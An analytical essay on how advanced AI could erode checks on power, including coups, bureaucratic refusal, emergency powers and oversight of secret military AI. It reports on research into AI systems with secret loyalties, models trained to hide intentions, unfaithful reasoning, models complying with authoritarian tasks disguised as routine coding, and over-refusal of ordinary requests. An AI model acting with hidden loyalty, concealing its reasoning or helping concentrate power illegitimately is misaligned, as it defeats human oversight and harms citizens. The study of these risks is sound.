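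Meanwhile, legislators climbed fences to get past the police, their staff piled furniture against the doors, and thousands of citizens gathered outside. At about one in the morning, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the vote had happened quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

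If the legislators had stayed at home, the soldiers' slowness would only have delayed the takeover. Yoon had also planned badly, sending troops after the news was already on television. But the legislators had a margin of perhaps an hour or two, and much of it came from officers' hesitation. A competent automated system for clearing flights would probably have approved the helicopters immediately, unless someone had already written a rule requiring a reason for the flight.

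### Ten officials or ten copies

Suppose an order requires ten officials and fails if any one of them refuses. If each is 90% likely to comply, regardless of what the others do, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If automation reduces the number of officials needed to two, the chance rises to 81%, even though each official is still just as likely to refuse.

Nixon's order was different because any one of several officials could carry it out. If each of three officials is 50% likely to comply, the chance that at least one will is about 88%. A large staff therefore restrains a leader only if the order needs many of them at once, or if the leader cannot easily replace those who refuse.

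Replacing the ten officials with ten AI systems would not restore the original odds. Copies of one model have had the same training, so, roughly speaking, they all comply or all refuse. In the table below, a model's percentage reflects uncertainty about how its developer trained it.

| Who has to carry out the order | Chance that it goes through |
|---|---|
| Ten independent officials, each 90% likely to comply | 35% |
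| Two independent officials, each 90% likely to comply | 81% |
| Ten copies of a model that is 90% likely to comply | 90% |
| Five copies each of two independently trained models, each 90% likely to comply | 81% |
| Ten copies of a model that is 10% likely to comply | 10% |

Ten copies of one model are a better check than the ten officials if the model's chance of complying is below 35%. So automation doesn't have to weaken this check, but it does move the decision whether to comply from many people at the time of the order to a few people who trained the model months earlier.

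This comparison simplifies both sides. Officials influence one another. When he refused, Ruckelshaus knew that Richardson had just done the same. Copies of a model also vary in their answers, depending on how the request is worded and what other information the model is given. That variation mostly helps the leader. If a model complies with one in ten rewordings of an illegal order, and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give the leader a 90% chance of at least one success. A human official would remember the earlier attempts and might tell someone about them.

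### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if a leader needs no human help. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. They stress that such AI would be far more capable than the systems of 2025. They argue that it would create three risk factors that could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

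Singular loyalty is an AI system's disposition to obey one leader above the law or the institution it serves. It can arise without deception. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can ask, with some justification, for military systems that follow the commander's orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine an army that buys robots during a tense standoff with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots would then carry out an illegal order.

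They also expect pressure in the other direction, since legislators and the press would scrutinise any system with weapons. But the right behaviour is difficult to specify in advance. In a constitutional crisis, for example, authorities disagree about what is legal, and a system that refused whenever in doubt would be useless to an army.

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. The three researchers think the likeliest beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. In experiments, developers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to find, and putting it into a major product would have taken a lot of work that colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI systems take over most AI development, fewer people will be in a position to notice. Replacing employees who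 could refuse to help would then make it easier to replace soldiers who could refuse orders. Detection methods should also improve, and Forethought leaves open whether detection or concealment will improve more.

The third factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Even if nobody automates the army, a few people with much better AI than everyone else could use it to design weapons, hack other people's systems or find weak points in constitutional safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs or a government takeover could leave fewer companies at the frontier. Within each company, executives might keep the strongest systems for themselves, citing security reasons. Forethought therefore recommends sharing access with several independent groups.

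The factors reinforce one another. For example, a company's openly obedient AI systems could help its chief executive make later systems secretly loyal, and a president with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

Singular loyalty has the strongest case of the three risks because it extends present practice. According to Forethought, today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If the operators are removed and nothing else changes, the system will be singularly loyal. Secret loyalty is more speculative because it requires both a technical advance and a failure of every audit. Exclusive access depends on how far ahead the leading developer gets. It would be less dangerous if several rival companies kept similar capabilities, though executives could still restrict access inside their own firms.

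### Slow armies

One objection is that armed forces buy equipment slowly. The United States chose the manufacturer of the F-35 fighter in 2001 but did not declare the first squadron ready for combat until 2015. Lawfare's article, which takes the danger seriously, concedes that governments are also slow and clumsy at adopting software. If armed forces keep relying on human soldiers for another twenty years, there may be plenty of time to design safeguards.

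Hadshar and her co-authors agree that armies will be cautious, but they doubt that caution will last. They expect military technology to advance very rapidly, so a country that waits risks falling behind its rivals. A war or the threat of one could also lead governments to skip tests. A coup does not require a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

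The war in Ukraine shows that armies can buy new weapons quickly in wartime. Ukraine had a small drone industry when Russia invaded in 2022, and by 2024 it was making more than a million drones a year. Nearly all of them still needed human pilots, so the war is much weaker evidence about whether armies will give up human control.

The point about battalions is also partly right, since automating some units weakens the check that soldiers provide without removing it. Prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers in Yoon's operation, out of armed forces of roughly half a million. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that coups resemble coordination games, in which most officers want to avoid fighting one another and join whichever side they expect to win. If a few automated units took the capital overnight, officers might expect the coup to succeed. But it would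 still need thousands of them to accept the result, and they might be less reluctant to fire on machines than on fellow soldiers.

Slow procurement probably makes a fully automated coup unlikely in the near future, at least in peacetime. It protects less against the automation of government office work, which requires only software and permission to use it.

### A president's preferences in every office

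Rozenshtein thinks AI could give an American president real control over the federal bureaucracy for the first time. His example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In January 2025 the Trump administration sent federal employees an email headed "Fork in the Road" inviting them to resign. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to sort the replies. A later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was essential. He argues that a model that can do this can also search every memo and chat message for disloyalty. Federal employees have little legal privacy at work, and Meta could not have withdrawn Llama 2 from DOGE, because anyone can download the model and run it.

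He then imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies could run every memo and recommendation through it to check for agreement with the president. It could also generate a position for the president on matters the president has never thought about, such as a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. Aides would periodically check a sample of its decisions with the president and correct the model if it drifted from the president's views.

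The DOGE example supports the claim about monitoring better than the claim about control, since sorting emails is very different from making decisions about wetlands. But monitoring alone would considerably weaken officials' ability to refuse orders. An official who quietly stalls relies on nobody noticing, and a system that reads all the office's messages would detect the stalling.

The president may not be fully in control, however. If the president has no opinion on organic labels, there is nothing to check the model's answer against. Much would depend on which speeches the aides included and which decisions they sampled. Power would still become concentrated, but some of it would go to whoever maintained the model.

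Rozenshtein also mentions a democratic argument for such a system, mainly to show where the unitary executive theory leads. Voters elect the president but not the officials who stall the president's policies. He thinks this is a bad argument, but it has some force. A president who wins an election on a lawful programme is entitled to expect officials to carry it out, and bureaucratic friction has frustrated many such programmes. However, a system built to remove that friction would transmit an unlawful order just as efficiently.

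The Supreme Court has since made it easier for presidents to dismiss officials. Congress had allowed presidents to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the Court held that this limit violated the constitution and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

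In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. The Court did not decide whether a president may directly dismiss lower-ranking officers, whom agency heads appoint, and the ruling may also affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. The three dissenting justices predicted chaos in the lower courts.

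*Slaughter* leaves the heads of these commissions in roughly the same position as Richardson in 1973. They can refuse an order, but the president can replace them. Replacing them has had a practical limit, because a new commissioner still needs experienced staff to get anything done. An AI workforce would make new commissioners much less dependent on those staff. Congress can respond by requiring an agency to have a minimum number of commissioners before it may act. This would give the Senate some leverage, because it confirms commissioners. A rule requiring some votes from the other party would be weaker, since the president can now dismiss the members who would cast them.

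### AI designed to obey the law

If refusal depends on training, an obvious remedy is to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should require this in high-stakes settings, above all in government. They contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the people they work for and break the law whenever the expected benefit to those people outweighs the expected penalties. Henchmen are especially dangerous when they work for officials, because legal immunities often protect officials from penalties.

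In one of their examples, a prisoner who needs daily medicine to avoid losing his eyesight insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will usually pay. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the medical staff acted on a note they believed, and the state itself may be immune. Preventing the act therefore matters more than it does with human officials.

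Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and judgments directly and could consult human lawyers in hard cases. Their proposal would start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agency could not deploy a system until tests showed that it followed the law rigorously, and courts could set aside directives from a system that did not. The systems would have legal duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this status with that of certain Spanish entities that lack legal personality.

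For a plainly illegal order, such as one to fire on a peaceful crowd, the proposal could work better than human conscience has. Problems arise when the law is unclear, and a capable leader would want to operate in those unclear areas. O'Keefe and colleagues raise most of these problems themselves. A system that relied on its own reading of the law might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them everywhere at once. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many of the rules that bind a president never come before a court.

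Predicting how courts will rule also gives little protection against workarounds that courts accept. A system that followed the Supreme Court's 1898 ruling would have administered Mississippi's poll tax and literacy test. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025 did not agree on whether such a system should stick to the text of a law or consider its purpose. They also note that automatic compliance comes close to perfect enforcement, and that perfect compliance by AI is probably not best for many laws.

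Who interprets the law for an AI system matters at least as much as how they interpret it. The president's interpretation binds the executive branch, and it usually comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002, that office advised the CIA that waterboarding was not torture. A law-following AI system that deferred to the office would have accepted the practice as lawful. One that did not defer would be overruling the president's lawyers, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could constitutionally require that.

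*Slaughter* makes this harder, because the majority reasoned that executive power must remain under the president's control. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. Congress might therefore have a better chance if it presented the requirement to follow the law as a rule about which AI systems agencies may buy.

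Giving the final word to judges creates a different risk. If every government system followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change how they all behave in an afternoon, and people would have strong reasons to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country should hear such disputes first.

None of these arrangements helps if the law itself is oppressive. China requires companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with political requests that were identical except for the place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the place was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. They were also more reluctant to help people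 organise than to help them express opinions, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. The experiment cannot show that regulation caused this, because training data and company choices also differ. But the pattern closely matches earlier findings that Chinese censors tolerate a fair amount of criticism but suppress collective action.

Human officials can disobey a bad law. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control at a Berlin Wall crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd without his superiors' permission. An AI system that strictly followed the law would have kept it closed.

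Similar problems arise when citizens use AI. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) describe "blind refusal", in which language models refuse to help people get around rules even if the rule is deeply unjust or the authority behind it is illegitimate. If models treat all law alike, a dissident's AI might refuse to help evade a decree that the government's AI helps enforce.

Supporters of law-following AI reply that the law is still a more legitimate guide than an AI company's values, because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it. This is a good reply in a working democracy, but it becomes less convincing as a leader gains control of the legislature and the courts, since the AI would then follow whatever laws and rulings they produced.

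### Developers' rules and how models behave

AI companies have written their own rules for their models, and some of these rules require more than obeying the law. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to courts, elections and a free press, and whether the action relies on secrecy. Anthropic also says Claude's support for checks and balances should not depend on the law requiring them.

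This deals directly with lawful workarounds, but it lets a private company's model judge a government's legitimacy. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is framed more as a limit on how people use them. The company says it will not allow people to use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes.

Two tests in 2026 examined whether models refuse. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, Andrew Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on methods that authoritarian governments have used. In March he tested five leading models on them, using other language models to score the answers. Newer versions have since replaced the five models. When he asked directly, Claude and GPT resisted every time and Gemini most of the time, while Grok complied with half the requests and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. Grok, for example, helped design a court reform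 that would end judicial independence while looking like modernisation.

The results changed when Hall disguised the work as routine programming help, such as fixing a bug, in software that plainly existed to score citizens' loyalty or find dissidents. All five models complied almost every time. Large organisations have long used a similar approach to get people to take part in things they might refuse to do if they saw the whole. This compliance is particularly worrying for an automated bureaucracy, where most systems would see only a small piece of the work. Hall's results do not settle how suspicious a model should be, and he acknowledges that a model that questioned every ambiguous request would be useless for ordinary administration.

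*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on more ordinary struggles for power in settings from offices to governments. It distinguished between requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, requests to make someone else lose power, and "power grabs", in which the user gains what another party loses.

| Type of request | Average share refused |
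|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Make another party lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from another party | 23.6% |
| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The ranking of refusal rates is encouraging, and the first three types ranked in the same order for every model. The rates themselves are harder to interpret because many power grabs are legitimate, such as competing for someone's job, and a perfect model would not refuse them all. The models also refused 20.3% of control requests that shifted no power, nearly as high a rate as for the power grabs, so much of what looks like resistance to power-seeking may be general caution. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% between models, so a leader who could choose the supplier could largely determine how often requests were refused.

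Martorell and colleagues also found that models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This tendency could be a safeguard in a government where AI systems pass instructions to one another, though an agency could presumably remove it through training.

Developers can improve their scores. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic had started using his scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors. He wants future scenarios kept secret, because a model that has trained on a test may have learned little beyond the test. He also thinks the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. Both tests used publicly available models, and Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so neither the tests nor the constitution shows how a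 version built for an army or an intelligence agency would respond to an illegal order.

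## Emergency powers, secrecy and speed

South Korea's legislators ended martial law because they voted before soldiers could stop them. When a leader acts faster than a legislature or court can respond, the action may achieve its purpose even if judges later rule it illegal. Emergency powers make this easier, and secrecy delays objections from outside the government. AI could speed up government action and also cause more emergencies that can be used to justify it.

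### How emergencies begin and end

The US constitution has no general emergency clause. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* quotes Justice Robert Jackson's explanation in *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel mills case, that the framers knew emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation". Presidents have sometimes claimed emergency authority anyway, as Abraham Lincoln did when he blockaded southern ports, but today they mostly rely on powers that Congress has given them.

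Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president declares an emergency by signing an order. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* reports that the Brennan Center has counted about 150 powers that a declaration can unlock, most of which need no approval from Congress. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that the declaration is the only real condition for nearly 100 statutory provisions.

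An emergency lasts for a year, and the president can renew it indefinitely. Congress originally kept the right to end one by a simple majority vote in each house. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot use such votes to bypass the president's veto. Congress now needs either the president's signature or two thirds of each house, so if the president vetoes, 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* counts only one emergency that Congress has effectively ended, the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, and President Biden signed that resolution.

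France gives its parliament more control. Under a law of 1955, the cabinet can declare a state of emergency, but it lapses after twelve days unless parliament extends it. The government declared one during the Paris attacks of November 2015, and police could then search homes without a judge's warrant. Parliament extended it six times, so it lasted almost two years, and then wrote milder versions of several of the powers into ordinary law. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council struck down the power to copy data from computers during these searches, only three months after parliament had created it, but police had made more than 3,000 searches by then.

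Roy's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also require Congress to approve states of emergency. France's experience suggests that such a rule forces a debate, but that frightened legislators may keep voting yes.

### Whether AI would make emergencies continuous

In the lecture that describes bureaucratic friction as a limit on presidents, Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers have also been naturally limited because wars ended and crises passed. He expects AI to remove this limit by letting foreign attackers find and exploit weaknesses in American infrastructure so easily that the threat never recedes. In his example, the power grid or the banks are attacked, and within hours the president invokes several emergency powers and AI systems start monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The attack ends after two days, but the monitoring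 continues, and the next emergency adds to it. Eventually the president's own AI systems might decide what counts as an emergency.

American emergencies have seldom been temporary in law. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that presidents are still renewing the emergencies declared over Iran in 1979 and the September 2001 terrorist attacks. According to Chachko's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, 54 emergencies are now active, up from 30 in 2013. Most Americans hardly notice them, because presidents have mainly used them to impose sanctions on foreigners.

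But their use at home is growing. Chachko counts sixteen declarations in the past fifteen years that dealt partly or wholly with domestic matters, thirteen of them in the past five. Diamond finds that President Trump issued about as many emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any other president since 2000 issued in four or eight years, excluding orders under the main sanctions law. The count is rough because it includes any order that contains the word "emergency". One order declared an energy emergency because the country supposedly produced too little energy. Agencies used it to keep coal plants open while the administration was obstructing wind farms.

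A president who wants to declare an emergency can therefore already find grounds for one. AI attacks would make the claim more believable, and judges would find it harder to reject than the energy emergency.

The closest recent example is an August 2026 order on the electrical grid. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, explains that it lets the energy secretary ban foreign equipment that might contain hidden "digital backdoors". Because the order responds to a possible future attack, no particular event would show that the emergency was over. But emergencies can end when voters choose a president who disagrees with them. TechRadar's *Trump signs order banning some foreign equipment from US energy grid* notes that Trump issued a nearly identical order in 2020. President Biden suspended it the following January, and the Energy Department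 later revoked it.

Governments may also come to treat constant threats as routine. The federal cybersecurity agency's automated systems already block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year without anyone having to declare an emergency. The main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, requires an "unusual and extraordinary" threat. An attack that happens every day is arguably neither, though judges have rarely questioned a president's claim that a threat meets this standard.

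Fear of AI could lead to emergency rule. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that concern about AI catastrophes may make officials comfortable using emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in December 2026, but as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can declare one. People who want to restrain AI companies could therefore end up giving the president more power.

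### What the courts did, and how long it took

American judges have often deferred to presidents in emergencies, accepting the government's assessment of a threat instead of making their own. They have also ruled against presidents in some important cases. The table gives the time from the start of each measure to the Supreme Court's judgment.

| Case | Measure | Time to judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
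| *Youngstown* (1952) | Seizure of steel mills | 8 weeks | Government lost |
| *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) | Travel ban, mostly on Muslim-majority countries | 9 months for the final version, 17 from the first | Government won |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | Emergency tariffs | 10 to 12 months | Government lost |
| *Hamdi* (2004) | Detention of a US citizen as an enemy combatant | About 2.5 years | Government lost |
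| *Korematsu* (1944) | Removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast | 2 years 9 months | Government won |
| *Boumediene* (2008) | Detention at Guantánamo without access to ordinary courts | 6 years 5 months | Government lost |

Six famous cases show that a government can do what it wants for months or years before losing in court, but they cannot show how long courts usually take.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. Truman gave the mills back. In the tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the US Supreme Court held six to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The customs agency then expected to refund about $166 billion. Importers can recover that money, but shoppers who paid higher prices probably cannot. Lakhdar Boumediene could not get back his years in Guantánamo. Five months after the Supreme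 Court let him challenge his detention, a judge found too little evidence to hold him.

Judges were slow, and their rulings did not always take effect right away. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025 but paused their decisions while the government appealed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The tariffs continued for almost nine more months. In June 2025 the Supreme Court also made it harder for a single judge to block a policy across the whole country.

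Chachko argues that courts have nevertheless become less deferential, under presidents of both parties. The Supreme Court struck down Biden's pandemic ban on evictions and his cancellation of student debt, both of which relied on emergency laws. In 2025 it intervened within weeks, much faster than in *Hamdi*, to require notice and a hearing for people whom Trump wanted to deport under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798. But on 15 March, before the Court acted, a judge ordered the government to turn around planes carrying more than 130 Venezuelans it was deporting under the law. The government flew them to El Salvador anyway, where they spent four months in prison.

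The tariff ruling may do little to limit a president in an AI emergency. The Court decided what IEEPA allowed the president to do and did not question whether the emergency was real. The statute expressly lets a president "investigate" and "block" transactions involving foreign property. The automated screening that Rozenshtein imagines would therefore be easier to defend in court than the tariffs were, at least when foreigners were involved.

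In the cases the government won, it relied on information that judges could not check. In *Korematsu*, the justices accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Government lawyers knew that the FBI and the communications regulator had contradicted reports of Japanese Americans signalling to enemy ships, but they did not clearly tell the Court. Researchers found the documents decades later, and a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court disowned the *Korematsu* ruling but upheld the travel ban, relying partly on an unpublished government review of other countries' security practices.

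### The double black box

Officials in those cases at least knew the reasons for their own decisions. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, expects this to change. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, and in a 2025 book of the same name, she describes agencies that work in secret using AI systems that even their programmers cannot fully explain. Officials inside these agencies may not understand decisions that outsiders cannot see.

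Rozenshtein illustrates the danger with an invented scenario. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the power grid in the eastern United States. Thirty milliseconds later, an AI system at US Cyber Command detects the probe and estimates a 99.7% probability that the probe is preparation for an attack. In less than a second, the system selects a counterattack under permissions officials granted in advance. Within three minutes, it has disabled foreign air defences and destabilised the other country's power grid. A Cyber Command officer finds out at 3:51, the president over breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day from CNN.

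Even *Youngstown*, the fastest case in the table, took about 26,000 times as long as this operation. No court or legislature could intervene in three minutes, so any review would have to happen before or after the operation.

The scenario probably exaggerates how suddenly such an attack could happen. Hackers usually need weeks or months to get into a military network before they can disable it, so people would have had earlier chances to object. Somebody also had to write the permissions, which Congress and the agency's lawyers could review in advance if they knew about them.

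**A legislator** would need to know that the operation had happened, what the system was allowed to do, how it had performed in tests, and which choices people had made. She would also need staff with security clearances who could understand this information. The law already requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. But Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, that notification rules assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system that advises commanders may run all day. Deeks worries that legislators will not even know how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether an intelligence report relied on AI. Legislators also may not want to know, since both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China.

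A judge deciding whether a government attack was lawful would need a plaintiff with the right to sue, proof of who caused the harm, access to classified evidence and a legal standard to apply. Each of these is often missing. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, saying that it was linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the attack had been justified, calling that a political question. With AI, even the attacker's identity may be hard to prove. Lawfare's article on AI in the executive branch warns that an agency's AI could, for example, hack a politician without revealing that it belonged to the government.

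A judge would also need to know whether the system's 99.7% estimate was accurate. The obvious test is to count how many of the past cases given that estimate were really preparations for an attack. But if the system counterattacks every time, nobody finds out what the other side would have done.

**An inspector general**, an agency's internal watchdog, is in the best position of the three. Inspectors general have clearances, can demand documents and do not need to wait for a lawsuit. They would still need the system's records, a copy of the model, technical staff and protection from dismissal. Contractors may hold some of the records and the model. The defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, but must then tell Congress why. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night. That September,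 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not notifying Congress, but she did not reinstate them.

### Military AI and human approval

In publicly known cases, AI mostly helps people in the armed forces and intelligence agencies make decisions. According to Just Security, the US Defense Department uses it to find threatening activity, and ultimately possible targets, in thousands of hours of drone footage. Rozenshtein reports that with Project Maven, the department's main system for this work, 20 people can do what used to take 2,000. In July 2025 the department awarded AI contracts worth up to $800 million. None of this proves that AI has started an operation without human approval, but secrecy makes that hard to rule out.

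A 2023 Defense Department directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel objects that it does not define "appropriate" or specify who is responsible if a weapon breaks the laws of war. The directive also exempts cyber operations, so it would not cover Rozenshtein's scenario. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, but not to publish the lists. Deeks observes that the executive branch has written nearly all the substantive rules on its own use of this technology. A later president can change them without Congress's approval.

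In early 2026 the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, partly because the company would not allow the military to use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

A person can also formally approve a decision without considering it carefully. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender suggested in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, people were involved in these decisions but exercised little judgment.

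### Whether machines would keep better records

AI systems could make later review easier by recording every input, instruction and approval as it happened. People often keep poor records when they expect trouble. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and in March 2025 senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group chat with some messages set to disappear. Lawfare's article raises the question of whether these AI systems could also update congressional committees in real time or comply automatically with subpoenas.

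Investigators could also rerun an AI system's decision with altered facts, which they cannot do with a general's decision. For example, they could change the target's nationality and see whether the system still recommended a strike.

These advantages depend on the system recording everything by default and on the people under review being unable to edit the record or turn off the recording. A copy should go to someone outside the agency who has a security clearance and enough technical help to use it. The agency must also keep the exact version of the model for a long time. *Boumediene* took more than six years, and AI companies often replace their models within one or two.

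Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a blog post responding to Deeks, suggests building systems that can be asked why they made a decision, but their explanations may be unreliable. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Investigators should therefore trust the recorded inputs and repeated tests more than the system's explanation.

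Good records help courts compensate victims and punish officials, and help Congress change the rules. They are less useful if nobody is clearly responsible. A complete record of the 3:47 a.m. operation might show that the system had stayed within its permissions and that the officer on duty had no time to stop it. Investigators would then have to ask who wrote the permissions, perhaps years earlier and under another president.

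## When the state no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes

Courts, legislatures and inspectors restrain a government, and so do the people it needs to staff its offices, pay its taxes and fight its wars, because they can refuse. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The regular army would not fire on them, so the elected government fled, and its supporters called a general strike. Trains stopped, much of Berlin lost water and electricity, the central bank refused to give Kapp money, and he gave up after four days.

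Economic leverage is the influence citizens have because a state or employer needs their work, taxes or military service. The 1920 general strike against Wolfgang Kapp's coup in Germany would have been much less effective if Berlin's trains, power stations and offices had run without workers.

People have leverage over a ruler only if the ruler needs them and they are able to refuse. Automation threatens that need, while surveillance mostly threatens the ability to refuse. Enslaved people in the American South produced enormous wealth, but this gave them little leverage because it also gave their owners a reason to stop them leaving. After the Black Death, English labourers were scarce and could demand higher pay, so Parliament passed a law in 1351 that set wages at their old level and punished people who refused to work for that pay.

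### Taxes in exchange for limits

The best-known study of rulers trading power for taxes is about England after the revolution of 1688, which Weingast also used to illustrate his coordination model. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the Stuart kings spent more than they received. They sold Crown lands and forced wealthy subjects to lend them money, and they did not repay a loan of 1617 until 1628. Parliament offered taxes if the kings would accept limits on their power. The kings preferred to look for money that did not need Parliament's consent, and in the 1630s new customs charges almost let Charles I govern without Parliament.

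Written limits did little to restrain the Crown while it had enough other income to manage without Parliament's money. Parliament banned the sale of most monopolies in 1624, for example, but the Crown kept finding ways around the ban. After 1688 Parliament had sole authority over new taxes and could audit spending. In return, it gave William III enough revenue for a major war against France. Lenders also came to trust the government, whose borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years.

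North and Weingast mention an older pattern that is closer to the worry about AI. Medieval kings usually honoured their debts, but several stopped when a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating there on a larger scale and gave him another source of money. Heavy royal taxes and a ban on lending at interest had already impoverished the Jewish community.

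The main criticism is that 1688 changed less than North and Weingast thought. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, and that Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries with weaker property rights. Other historians point out that Parliament already legally controlled taxation by 1660.

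Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts that many of the rules were old but argues that Parliament used them differently. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life, so the money it could threaten to cut off was only about 7% of his income. It granted William III his taxes for short periods, which raised the share to about 69%. By 1700, tax receipts were three times their 1665–1685 average.

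Cox's version is better evidence for economic leverage than the original. Parliament's right to control taxes was much the same under both kings, but only William needed its approval again within months. However, the people with this leverage were the rich landowners and merchants whom Parliament represented. Most English people would not get the vote for another two centuries.

### How other people got the vote

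In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites shared power because they feared revolution. An elite facing unrest can promise to share its wealth, but people have little reason to believe the promise because the elite can break it once the unrest ends. Giving people the vote is more convincing because they can then set taxes themselves.

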